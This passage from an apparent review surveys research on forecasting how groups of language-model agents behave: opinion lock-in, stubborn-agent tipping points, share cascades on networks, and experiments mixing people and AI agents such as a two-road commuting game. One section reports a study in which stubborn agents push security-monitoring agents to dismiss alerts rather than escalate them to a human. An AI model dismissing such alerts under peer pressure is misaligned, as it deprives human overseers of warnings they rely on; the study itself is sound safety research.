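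De Marzo and colleagues used this calculation to forecast which pairs of opinions could keep a group on the opinion it prefers less. They then tested 20 pairs per model by starting groups with 95% support for the less preferred opinion. The forecast correctly separated the pairs where groups kept that opinion from those where they returned to the preferred one. More than 60% of all pairs were forecast to carry this risk for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. Complete agreement is therefore no sign of a good decision, a point De Marzo also makes in AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

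The same equation forecasts how many stubborn agents, which never change their choice, are needed to tip a group. In the example with b = 2 and h = 0.1, about 15 stubborn supporters of B would tip 50 ordinary agents that had settled on A. The group would stay with B after the stubborn agents left, and about 6 stubborn supporters of A could then tip it back. De Marzo and colleagues measured such thresholds by adding and removing stubborn agents step by step. The measurements for individual pairs scattered around the forecasts, but the averages followed them closely. A group's current state depended on its past even though its agents had no memory.

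Mean-field forecasts leave out chance, which can decide the outcome in a small group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which agents meet in random pairs and try to choose the same word from two options. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The researchers recorded the model's word probabilities for every possible memory, so they could simulate large groups without querying the model again. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always settled on the word the mean-field calculation predicted. That size was as small as 2 agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another.

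Groups often settled on a different word from the one their agents preferred at the start. When choosing between "her" and "his", agents on all four models began with nearly the same slight preferences, but groups on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". The outcome depended on how agents responded to their memories, which a test of their first choice could not measure.

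### Cascades on a network

In all these experiments, agents saw the whole group or met its members at random. On a social network, an agent sees only its own contacts, and some agents have many more contacts than others. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) measured how the number of contacts affects an agent's response, and compared the resulting forecasts with full simulations.

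Their networks have 1,000 agents, all running on the small open model Mistral 7B. Some agents, the seeds, share a post at the start. Each time more of an agent's contacts share the post, the program prompts the model to decide whether the agent shares it too. The prompt describes a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, gives the text of the post, and states how many of the accounts the user follows support it. The program may prompt the model again for an agent that declines, but an agent cannot undo sharing. Two of the four posts are about migration, one is about defunding the police and one about the right to own a gun.

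To measure the response function, Baumann and Starnini put the same question to the model outside any network. They asked it 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of contacts who had shared, which kept the standard error of each probability below about 3.5 percentage points.

How often an agent shared a post depended on how many of its contacts had shared it, not only on the fraction. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared, the agent shared at most 1% of the time, whatever the post, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The table shows how many contacts must have shared a post before an agent is more likely than not to share it. The ranges cover the four posts.

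| Contacts | Fraction needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

These agents followed neither of the rules in classic models of contagion, which assume that people act only after a fixed fraction or a fixed number of their contacts have acted. The wording of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of its three contacts had shared the post, an agent passed on the gun post 82% of the time and each of the other posts at most 23% of the time.

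A forecast of the cascade also has to account for agents deciding again whether to share each time another contact shares. If an agent that hasn't already shared does so with a probability of 5% after one contact shares, 10% after a second and 20% after a third, the probability that it has shared after all three is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 32%.

The forecaster then applies the self-consistency equation to the network's links, solving for q, the probability that a given contact ends up sharing the post. That contact's decision depends on its other contacts, each of which also shares with probability q, so the equation must return the same q that is put into it. Suppose that everyone has four contacts, and that an agent ends up sharing with a probability of 5% if one of its other three contacts shares, 80% if two do and 100% if all three do. If 12% of the agents are seeds, the cascade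 stops when q reaches about 26%. If 13% are seeds, no low value of q satisfies the equation, and the post reaches everyone. The forecaster can find this tipping point without simulating any agents.

Baumann and Starnini's calculation also covers agents with different numbers of contacts. They tested it on two random networks, where agents average two and five contacts respectively, and on a network with hubs, where most agents have three to five contacts but one can have as many as 155. For each post and network, they ran 100 full simulations at up to 12 shares of seeds. The forecasts closely matched the cascades' average size and tipping points. On the network with hubs, the share of seeds needed to reach half of the agents ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, depending on the post. The forecasts were least accurate for the police post, which spread somewhat more easily than predicted.

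They then averaged the response function over all numbers of contacts and made the forecasts again. On the network with hubs, the new forecasts of the cascade's size differed from the full ones by 17 to 38 percentage points on average, and they wrongly predicted that posts would take off from almost no seeds. Much of this error arose because the average counted every number of contacts equally, so agents with ten or more contacts, who make up 11% of the network, had 94% of the weight. Weighting each number by how many agents have it still left an error of at least 2.9 points for every post and network.

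The averaged response could also underestimate sharing. On the sparsest network, it put the chance that an agent with one sharer among its three contacts would share the gun post at 45% instead of 82%, and so missed a large cascade. For the police post on the two random networks, the averaged forecast happened to come closer to the full simulations than the detailed one did. The error from leaving out the number of contacts is zero when everyone has the same number and grows as the numbers become more unequal. There is no simple correction for it, because on a given network it still differs between posts by a factor of about two.

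The detailed forecasts could be expected to match well, because each simulated agent decides only from the numbers in its prompt, and Baumann and Starnini had measured its response to exactly those numbers. The failures are more instructive, because a forecaster who tested agents in a single large group would have had no warning of them. Measuring everything took about two million queries per post, and the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts.

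The network can affect how quickly agents agree, and occasionally what they agree on, even when they cannot see how many contacts they have. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, ran the word game described above on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. On the sparsest networks, agreement took up to 12 times as long as in a group where any agent can meet any other. The winning word changed in only 2 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, so a correct forecast of the winner in such a group would usually have been correct on a network too.

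A forecast of the tipping point made for a fully mixed group would not have held on networks. On the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, the median share of stubborn agents needed to overturn an established word was 3% if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest contacts. For most of the models, groups on networks were easier to tip than fully mixed ones. A safety margin calculated for a fully mixed group may therefore overstate how many stubborn agents a group on a network can withstand.

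### Sealed forecasts with a stubborn minority

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, made sealed forecasts of how far a stubborn minority would sway a group of agents. Twelve agents running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B decide whether to escalate a security alert to a human or dismiss it. They meet in random pairs, choose without seeing their partner's choice, and remember their last five encounters. The prompt rewards them for matching their partner, so the pressure to conform comes from the instructions. After 15 rounds, Magistrali and Shani replace some agents with stubborn ones that always dismiss the alert.

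Magistrali and Shani took the response function from the records of 12 groups without stubborn agents. For each number d from 0 to 5, they calculated g(d), the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when d of its last five partners did. Suppose now that k of the 12 agents are stubborn and the others dismiss with probability m. A remembered encounter is then a dismissal with probability

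φ = ((12 − k)m + k)/12

If the five memories are independent, the chance of remembering exactly d dismissals follows the binomial distribution, as with d heads in five tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability φ. Weighting each g(d) by that chance gives the probability that an ordinary agent dismisses the alert, and the forecast is the m for which this probability is again m:

m = Σ C(5, d) × φ^d × (1 − φ)^(5−d) × g(d)

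Here C(5, d) is the number of ways to choose d of the five encounters. With four stubborn agents and a trial value of 0.65 for m, φ is (8 × 0.65 + 4)/12, or about 0.77, and an agent remembers five dismissals out of five about 26% of the time. The value of m that reproduces itself is 0.654.

| Stubborn agents | Forecast | Measured | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 | 0.007 |
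| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 | 0.034 |

All three forecasts were within 0.008 of the measured average. Magistrali and Shani's criterion for success, an error of at most 0.05 in two of the three cases, was very loose, and they point out that a constant forecast of 0.65 would also have passed. But that constant would have been off by 0.029 on average, five times the average error of the real forecasts. Some of the precision was luck, because there were only four runs per case and a later analysis found that errors in the response function and in the assumption of independent memories had partly cancelled each other out.

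The method also worked in larger groups of 24 and 48 agents, where every forecast was within 0.05 of the result. But the measured averages were usually a little lower than predicted, and in 8 of 12 conditions they fell below the narrower range that Magistrali and Shani had forecast.

Two of the alerts show why the forecast needed the group's records. They differ only in a minor log entry, which is missing from one alert but has arrived late in the other and matches the rest. An agent deciding alone dismissed the alert with the missing entry 39% of the time and the complete one 34% of the time, a gap of about 4 points. In groups without stubborn agents, agents dismissed the complete alert more often, by 28 points.

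An agent deciding alone has no encounters to remember, so its answer doesn't show how it responds to the choices of others. In a group, the agents' responses to one another create feedback. If a rise of 1 point in the group's average makes each agent s points more likely to dismiss, a lasting difference of 1 point in the agents' responses grows to 1/(1 − s) points in the group. For the complete alert, Magistrali and Shani calculate that s is at most 0.904, so a difference of 3 points could grow to as much as 31. This feedback could explain the size of the gap but not why its direction reversed. The original gap was also not robust, since it almost vanished when the prompt listed the option to dismiss first.

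Magistrali and Shani also tried to measure the response function on a single agent by giving it invented memories. The resulting forecast for the complete alert was 18 points too high, even without stubborn agents. The approach worked well on a task with an explicit rule against dismissing the alert, where the model's behaviour varied little. For borderline decisions, a developer may therefore have to observe a small group in ordinary operation before forecasting how that group will behave under pressure.

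An s below 1 also implies that the group has only one stable average, unlike the groups with two stable states in the previous examples. The average should then return to its old level once the stubborn agents are gone, and in the experiments it did return to within the forecast range. However, the uncertainty range for s includes values above 1. The forecasts also cover only the average, so they do not predict spells in which at least three-quarters of a group's ordinary agents dismiss the alert. Some groups had such spells again after the stubborn agents had left.

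### When an average can stand in for a group

Itkin examines when a forecaster can safely replace a population with its average, which depends largely on what the agents see. If they all respond to the same figure, such as an inflation rate, the only error comes from the randomness of individual choices, which averages out in a large group.

If agents see different things, the accuracy of a forecast based on their average view also depends on the shape of their response. Suppose each agent acts with a probability equal to the square of the share of others it believes have acted. When all agents see the true share of 40%, each acts with a probability of 16%. When half see 20% and the other half see 60%, the probabilities are 4% and 36%, which average 20%. A forecast based on the average view is then 4 percentage points too low, however many agents there are. If the response were a straight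 line, the agents' two errors would cancel out and the forecast would be correct.

Itkin measured this effect with DeepSeek playing households in a simulated economy, deciding whether to work and how much to spend. The spending response was almost a straight line, so forecasts would keep improving up to about 25,000 agents. The work response levelled off at high values, and the forecast stopped improving at about 29 agents, leaving an error of 0.018.

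Errors also persist when agents share a misleading view with their neighbours, for example because a platform shows each community its own feed. The number of independent errors then equals the number of communities, so a million agents in five communities provide only five to average out. A forecaster can fix this by calculating a separate average for each community. Itkin tested these claims about shared and separate feeds on 13 sets of answers from models made by five companies, and the claims held for 12 sets.

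Itkin wrote down predictions for these tests in advance, but two of the five predictions about the work decision failed, and the curvature explanation came afterwards. Itkin also acknowledges saving the predictions together with their results, so the record doesn't show which came first. The predictions are therefore weaker evidence than Magistrali and Shani's sealed forecasts.

Memory complicates forecasting from a group's average, because two groups with the same average today may have different histories. When Itkin gave DeepSeek a record of earlier encounters, those encounters together influenced its attitude 47% as much as the current one did. Nearly all of that influence came from the most recent few, so a forecast would need to track only a short history. Lasting relationships are harder to handle, because a single average for the whole group doesn't show who has been meeting whom.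 In Passaro and colleagues' word game, agents given one pair of words never reached agreement when they met at random, but did on sparse networks where they kept meeting the same partners.

A forecast can also succeed without capturing how the agents behave. The simulated economy had been reported to reproduce Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises. Itkin found an even stronger relationship when households decided whether to work by tossing a coin. Output in the simulation depends almost entirely on how many households work, so the law holds however the agents make that decision.

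### Newer models, richer agents and people

The best-tested forecasts are for small models that choose between two options and remember little or nothing. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic agents in more than 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents. Each agent had its own persona or area of expertise and discussed mathematics problems or political statements over eight rounds, exchanging written messages with friendly and unfriendly contacts. El and colleagues fitted a response function to some of these discussions and used it to predict other discussions, on new questions.

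They scored the predictions so that always predicting that an agent would repeat its last answer would get 50%. Given the current state of a group, their model scored 75% to 86% on the agents' next answers. Given only the opening answers, it scored 61% to 77% on the rest of the discussion. A model in which agents respond to the average of the whole group did worse, at about 54% to 74% on the next answer, because it ignored who was in contact with whom. The approach also worked for groups of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so it is not limited to small or identical models.

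Predicting the outcome for a particular group was much harder. When El and colleagues ran the same group four times with the same question, personas and contacts, the runs often ended differently. One might end with a lasting majority and another with a reversal. The model was much better at forecasting how often each kind of outcome would occur across many groups, with an average error of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics.

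These agents only had to choose between two answers. Agents that use tools, make plans or negotiate have far more possible actions, and their responses may depend on the content of a message as well as on how many others agree. Magistrali and Shani's forecasts counted only the agents' choices, and they were too high when the agents could read one another's reasons. A developer can add such details to the response function, but each one multiplies the number of situations to measure, and the developer has to measure them again for each new version of the model.

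People cannot be measured this way. A person who answered one of Baumann and Starnini's questions every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 230 days to answer the two million for a single post. Unlike the model, the person would also remember earlier questions, which might change their answers. Researchers therefore have to estimate the response function for the humans in a mixed group from a few choices by each of many people. Those people may also respond differently once they know that some of the others are machines.

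## Experiments that put people and AI agents in the same group

Researchers can only measure how people respond to AI agents by putting the two together, usually for less than an hour and with a small payment to the human participants. The most useful experiments also run the same task with people only and with agents only, so that researchers can compare a forecast based on the unmixed groups with what the mixed groups do. A Japanese team did this in September 2026 with a task simple enough to work out by hand.

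### Two roads and one warning

In the game that Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, describe, commuters choose between two identical roads each morning. If n of the N commuters take a road, the trip on it lasts

20 + 80n/N

minutes. That is about 20 minutes on an almost empty road, 60 on a road with half of the traffic and 100 on a road with all of it. If a share p takes one road and 1 − p the other, the mean travel time is

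p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 20 + 80(p² + (1 − p)²)

Since p² + (1 − p)² equals ½ + 2(p − ½)², this simplifies to

60 + 160(p − ½)²

The mean travel time is lowest, at 60 minutes, when traffic splits evenly between the two roads. An even split is also a Nash equilibrium, because a commuter who switched alone would slow the other road and gain nothing.

The first players were 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Each agent saw the rules, its own road and travel time for each of the last five days, and a traffic broadcast that was the same for everyone. The prompt also included an instruction to consider how the other drivers might react. Ezaki and colleagues tried four broadcasts, with ten runs of 60 days each.

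| Broadcast | Mean travel time (minutes) | Agents changing roads each day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 66% |
| Tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | 71% |
| The same tip plus a warning | 95 | 7% |

Without a broadcast, nearly all the agents left the slow road each morning, and the jam moved to the road they switched to. The tip alone brought the traffic close to an even split. The warning added one sentence to the tip, saying that many drivers would probably see the same information and switch, so the road might become congested. With the warning, about 96% of the agents crowded onto the other road and stayed there.

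With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would take 26.4 minutes, saving about 69. Hardly any agents switched, although each had a record of its own slow trips. When Ezaki and colleagues continued the ten runs to day 100, the crowding persisted in every group.

A developer who read one agent's answer would have found nothing wrong with it, because avoiding the road named in the tip is the best choice if other drivers are going to follow the tip. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. But all 50 agents avoided the road, so the predicted crowd never came, and the next day's broadcast named the same empty road and repeated the same warning.

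A standard learning model would have been little help in forecasting these results. Ezaki and colleagues simulated agents that estimate each road's travel time from experience and usually take the one that seems faster. Publishing the previous day's travel times raised the mean travel time from 61 to 91 minutes for these agents, but lowered it from 96 to 71 for the GPT agents. The learning model also could not represent the warning, so it predicted that adding it would change nothing.

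The jam depended on the message the agents were receiving at the time rather than on habit. When travel times replaced the tip and warning on day 31, at least 96% of the agents chose the empty road the next morning and jammed that one instead. Within a few days the mean travel time had fallen to around 70 minutes.

The number of agents who received the warning also mattered. When 12 of the 50 got it and the rest got yesterday's travel times, the mean travel time was 63.5 minutes, shorter than when all 50 got the warning or all 50 got the travel times. Simple averaging explains why. About 70% of agents took the emptier road after seeing travel times and 4% did after the warning, so a group with 30% warned should split about evenly between the roads. For 12 warned agents, this calculation gives 60.2 minutes, which is too low because it leaves out day-to-day swings.

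### Differences between models and reasoning settings

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the comparison of the tip with and without the warning on other models and settings, with five runs of each.

| Model and setting | Tip (minutes) | Tip plus warning (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 |
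| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (its default) | 92.4 | 89.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 |

In every setting but one, the warning made agents avoid the advertised road more and lengthened the average trip. The exception was GPT-6 Luna with its default reasoning, whose agents already avoided that road after the tip alone. The size of the effect was much less consistent than its direction. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini agents largely avoided the jam, but agents using the newer Luna did worse, so a developer could not have assumed that one model's result would hold for the other.

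The small effects for Claude and Gemini are not reassuring either, because only about a quarter of their agents followed the tip even without a warning, so their trips were already slow. A test that measured only the change caused by the warning would have rated Claude the most robust of the models without reasoning, although its agents spent longer on the road than most.

The results also depended on wording. One paraphrase of the warning left the result for GPT-5.4 mini unchanged, while another reduced the mean to 83 minutes. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning reduced the mean to 86 minutes, but adding them to the plain tip raised it from 64 to 80. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that combined different models, which might have been less likely to move together.

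### People on the same roads

The researchers then recruited 240 people online to play in twelve rooms of 20, for 40 rounds. Half the rooms saw the previous day's travel times and half saw the tip with the warning. Mean travel times were 62.0 and 61.8 minutes respectively, about what 20 people would get by tossing coins. Groups of 20 GPT agents took 73 and 96 minutes with the same messages.

People responded to the warning in different ways. Of the 119 who answered a questionnaire about it, 38 said they usually took the road that looked faster, and 47 said they took the other one because they expected people to switch. These habits roughly cancelled out, and on average people followed the tip 51% of the time. The habits were also stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between a person's tendency in the first half of the session and in the second. The GPT agents hardly differed from one another,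 and 98 out of 100 followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days. In a different game, *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) likewise found that people settled into steady choices while language models kept changing theirs.

Variety is a plausible reason for the even split, but the experiment did not isolate its effect, because the instructions also differed. Only the agents were prompted to think about how others might react.

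Another 240 people played in 24 mixed rooms of 20 players, each including 5, 10 or 15 GPT agents. Everyone received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents but not how many or which ones, and the agents' prompt did not mention people.

A simple way to forecast a mixed group's behaviour is to assume that people and agents will act as they did in unmixed groups. If people still follow the tip 51% of the time and agents 3%, then 27% of a group with ten of each will take the advertised road. Ezaki and colleagues call the distance from an even split the imbalance, which here would be 0.23. The table compares forecasts made this way with the results.

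| | 5 agents | 10 agents | 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance if nobody adapts | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Observed imbalance | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| People following the tip | 65% | 83% | 91% |
| Mean travel time, whole room (minutes) | 61.3 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
| Mean travel time, people | 61.3 | 57.2 | 43.5 |
| Mean travel time, agents | 61.2 | 66.5 | 80.2 |

The forecast was right about the agents, which followed the tip at most 2% of the time in mixed groups, but wrong about the people. In an all-human group, the road named in the tip was about as likely to be slow as fast the next day, so people had little reason to prefer it. With 15 agents avoiding it, that road stayed nearly empty and the tip named it every day. The wording was the same, but the tip now reliably identified the faster road.

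People's choices changed as if they had noticed. In rooms with 15 agents, the share following the tip rose from 62% in rounds 2 to 5 to 95% in the last ten. Across the mixed rooms, people changed roads 73% of the time after a slow trip and 22% after a fast one, compared with 47% and 43% in all-human rooms with the same message. A response function measured in all-human rooms therefore reflected both people's reaction to the warning and what usually followed it, and only the wording stayed the same in the mixed rooms.

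A better forecast keeps the agents' measured policy and assumes that people take whichever road is faster. With 5 agents on the crowded road, an even split requires 10 of the 15 people, or 67%, to follow the tip, and 65% did. With 10 agents, all 10 people must follow it. With 15 agents, an even split is impossible, because even if all 5 people follow the tip, 15 players remain on the other road, an imbalance of 0.25. The forecast travel times are then 60, 60 and 70 minutes, all within two minutes of the results. A straight line between the all-human and all-agent times would have given 70, 79 and 87 minutes.

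This calculation was made after the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than a sealed forecast, but it uses only information available before the mixed rooms opened. Although equilibrium predicted people's first choices badly in Zhu and colleagues' games, here it describes well how people behave when they get quick feedback for 40 rounds on agents that never change.

A group's average travel time can hide a large difference between people and agents. In groups of 5 people and 15 agents, the average trip took 71 minutes, compared with 96 minutes in all-agent groups. People averaged 43.5 minutes, more than 50 minutes below the all-agent average, while agents averaged 80.2, only about 16 minutes below it. These times are close to the 40 and 80 minutes that trips take when five players use one road and fifteen use the other. Across all the mixed groups, 129 of the 240 people averaged less than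 an hour, but no agent did. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that if clients bear their agents' delays, those who delegate could end up worse off than those who don't. They did not test this, because the agents in the game had no clients.

They also list several weaknesses in the comparison between rooms. The 24 rooms formed eight sets of three, and imbalance rose with the number of agents in every set, which gives a p-value of 0.004 if the sets are independent. But some sets shared recruitment sessions. If linked sets are counted as one, so few independent units remain that the lowest possible p-value is 0.06, or 0.25 under the strictest grouping. Rooms that needed more people filled first, so the number of agents in a room was related to when its people arrived. The researchers also completed six rooms after seeing earlier results. Even so, every room with 15 agents was more unbalanced than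 every room with fewer. A larger limitation is that all the agents in the mixed rooms ran on GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, the setting with the most extreme response to the warning.

### Earlier experiments with simple bots

Before language models, researchers mixed people with programs that followed a few fixed rules. In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis added bots to networks of people trying to solve a coordination problem. Bots that acted partly at random helped, apparently because the randomness moved the groups away from poor solutions.

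Their next study, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), put each group of 16 people in a network. In each of 30 rounds, a person could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or pay nothing. Some pairs could then make or break a link. The researchers added 16 bots, each linked to one person. The bots always cooperated, and some also offered that person an extra chance to change a link with somebody else.

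| What the bots offered | People cooperating at the start | People cooperating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65% | 36% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 70% | 32% |
| A random change of link | 67% | 68% |
| A chance to cut a link to a defector | 60% | 79% |

Bots that only cooperated, or that copied their neighbour's last move, hardly slowed the decline. Copying the last move, known as tit-for-tat, is a good strategy for two players, but its success in pairs did not predict its effect on a group. When bots introduced defectors to cooperators, cooperation fell about as far as it did without bots. People cooperated more when a larger share of their neighbours did, so giving a cooperator a new neighbour who defected made that person less likely to cooperate.

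An agent that succeeds in one group may not succeed in another. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) gave each of six players 40 units of money and ten rounds to pay into a common fund. If the fund fell short of 120 units, all six had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. Groups of people reached the target in 8 of 12 games. When people instead chose or configured agents to play for them, groups succeeded in 20 of 23. The researchers then mixed agents from successful groups with people, and these groups succeeded in 11 of 16. With so few groups, the difference between the all-human groups and the groups of agents could be due to chance, since two more successes would have put the all-human groups at 83%, close to the agents' 87%.

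The group-formation game in Tsvetkova and colleagues' review, where mixed groups did worse than groups of only people or only bots, comes from Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021), *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game*. Thirty players in three colours swapped places on a network to bring their own colour together. The all-human groups reached the maximum score in all four of their games, and the mixed groups never did. The bots imitated people, but Takko and colleagues had fitted them to an earlier version of the game in which everyone shared one goal. The new version rewarded people mainly for their own colour, so the bots' model of human behaviour was out of date, and the bots kept breaking up their own clusters to let others through.

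### Talking and searching with language models

Unlike these bots, a language model can talk to its partners. *Playing Against the Machine* tested what difference this makes in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 180 people playing against GPT-5.2 and 54 against one another. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another.

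People who could not talk to the AI cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. The AI's behaviour barely changed. It cooperated in the first round of at least 89% of games, with or without a chat, whereas people did so in 50% to 65% of games without a chat and 85% to 93% of games with a chat before every round. Someone who tested only the model's moves would have had no reason to expect the increase, because nearly all of it came from the people.

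People nearly always kept their written promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their written threats to punish only about half the time. In an earlier experiment with human pairs, repeated conversation led to more cooperation than a single conversation. A forecast based on those pairs would have overestimated the benefit of repeated conversation with the AI, because the AI rarely defected first and there was seldom a breakdown in cooperation to repair.

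In other tasks, having people in the group changes what the AI produces. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players guessed a hidden word such as "compass". After each guess, they saw a score for how close its meaning was to the hidden word, up to about 202 for the word itself. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. In most versions, a new player took over each round and saw only the best guess from earlier rounds. In mixed games, the next player was randomly either a person or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

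The best guess in a round scored 88 on average in mixed games and 65 in games with Gemini alone. Groups of people scored in between. When Gemini played alone, it stayed close to the hint in 99% of rounds, even when the hint was poor, and only 37% of the words in a game were distinct. In mixed games, the same model with the same prompt found better and more varied words. People's own scores did not change significantly.

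The model had learned nothing from the people. It still searched near the hint, but some of the hints now came from people who had jumped to a different area of meaning. Turning up the randomness of Gemini's output made its guesses slightly more varied but didn't improve its scores, and a mixture of Gemini and GPT-5.1 reached only 73. The variety of an AI system's output in a solo test can therefore be a poor guide to its variety in a group, even if its policy stays fixed. Mixing people and AI mostly helped groups improve faster. All-human groups had caught up by the last two rounds, so there was little difference in the final scores.

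*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants passed statements about whether red meat causes disease around a network of 25 positions. Each participant picked the statement their neighbours would most likely agree with and rewrote it. After eight rounds, the spread of opinion was 0.45 among people, 0.36 among agents running on the model Grok, and 0.20 in a network of half people and half agents. The human and mixed networks ran only once each, so these differences may not appear again if the experiment is repeated. Telling the agents to give their own opinion instead raised their spread from 0.36 to 0.57, a larger difference than the one between people and agents.

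As in the group-formation game, interpolating between the results for unmixed groups would have failed in these newer designs. In the word search, mixed groups did better than both kinds of unmixed group. On the two roads, 5 agents out of 20 made almost no difference to the average trip, while 15 made a large one. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) similarly reports that groups that had to agree on how to describe things passed through three distinct regimes as the share of agents rose. Whether interpolation predicts too high or too low depends on the task, because mixing helps if people and agents make different mistakes, as in the word search, and hurts if they are working towards different goals.

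### Knowing that a partner is a machine

Most of these experiments can't show whether people respond to the word "AI" or to what the AI does, because both change at once. To separate the two, Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025), in *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, had 1,997 people play the same game against the same 20 scripted bots. About half of the people saw their opponents labelled "Bots", and the rest saw them labelled "Players".

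A person who cooperated got 6 points for every bot that also cooperated and 4 for every bot that defected. A person who defected got 10 points for every bot that cooperated and 0 for every bot that defected. If a share f of the bots cooperates, cooperation earns an average of 4 + 2f points per bot and defection earns 10f. The two are equal at f = ½, and otherwise the choice that fewer bots make earns more. Over 11 rounds, the share of cooperating bots rose from 10% to 90%.

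Knowing about the bots made people more likely to describe their opponents' play as random, but it changed their choices by only about 1 percentage point. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. In both groups, people cooperated 64% of the time when half the bots cooperated and still 52% of the time when 90% did, although defection then earned 9 points per bot and cooperation 5.8.

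Verginer and colleagues also conclude that 30% of people irrationally followed the herd, because these people cooperated more often when most bots did. This conclusion is less certain, because they compare the 30% with zero. With five rounds in which most bots cooperated and five in which most did not, someone choosing at random would have a 38% chance of being counted as a herder. The bonus rule that made the less popular choice pay more was also deliberately hard to see, so some of the 30% may have been confused or choosing at random.

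Other results are consistent with the small effect of the label. When Shirado and Christakis told people which neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots, the bots that helped people cut links to defectors still raised cooperation. In the road game, people adapted to the agents' behaviour without knowing how many agents there were. Their estimates of the share of AI players averaged 63%, 67% and 69% when the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%.

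The label does seem to matter when people have no other information about the other player. Barak and Costa-Gomes's students guessed lower against language models before seeing any results. In the earlier studies that *Playing Against the Machine* reviews, people's reluctance to cooperate with machines was clearest in one-round games without conversation. In the paper's own experiment, which had a chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person. The difference appeared in the first round but was no longer statistically detectable in the last three games. The experiment had no human pairs without a chat, so it cannot show whether conversation removed a reluctance to cooperate with machines or there was none to begin with.

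This suggests measuring people's first reactions with the label they will see, and their later behaviour with the actual agent. Players in the road experiment would not have learned which road was empty from a stand-in that was only labelled "AI".

### From short paid games to longer use

The stakes in these experiments were small. A person in the road game received £4.50 for taking part and up to £2 more for short trips. Under the bonus formula, averaging 43.5 minutes per trip instead of 60 earned a person 41 pence more. People adapted even for this small reward, which suggests they would also adapt to save a real quarter of an hour, provided they could see the saving.

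The faster road was unusually easy to spot in this experiment. Each round took about 22 seconds, so 40 days of commuting took a quarter of an hour, and every player's travel time and last five trips were on the screen. There were only two roads, and with 15 agents the same one was always faster. Real drivers have more routes, and accidents and weather make them harder to compare. Drivers might take much longer to find the road that the agents avoid, so the forecast that assumes nobody adapts could hold for weeks.

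The participants were also a narrow group of online volunteers and students, and in several experiments they did not know that AI agents were present. The people in the word search never learned whether a hint came from Gemini, whereas an office worker usually knows which suggestions come from an AI agent and may discount them.

The sizes of the effects are therefore unlikely to carry over. In the road game alone, the same warning did anything from shortening the average trip by 3 minutes to lengthening it by almost 30, depending on the model and its settings. The direction in which people adapt is a safer basis for a forecast, because the incentive behind it also exists outside the laboratory.

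Longer use would also give the agents' owners time to react, which nobody could do for the agents in the experiment. An owner whose agent took 80 minutes every day would probably change the agent's instructions or its source of traffic news. If many owners did this at once, their agents could all switch roads together, as the all-agent groups did when the broadcast changed. In a mixed room, they would switch to the road the people were using.

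## Records of bots and people in markets, on Wikipedia and on Moltbook

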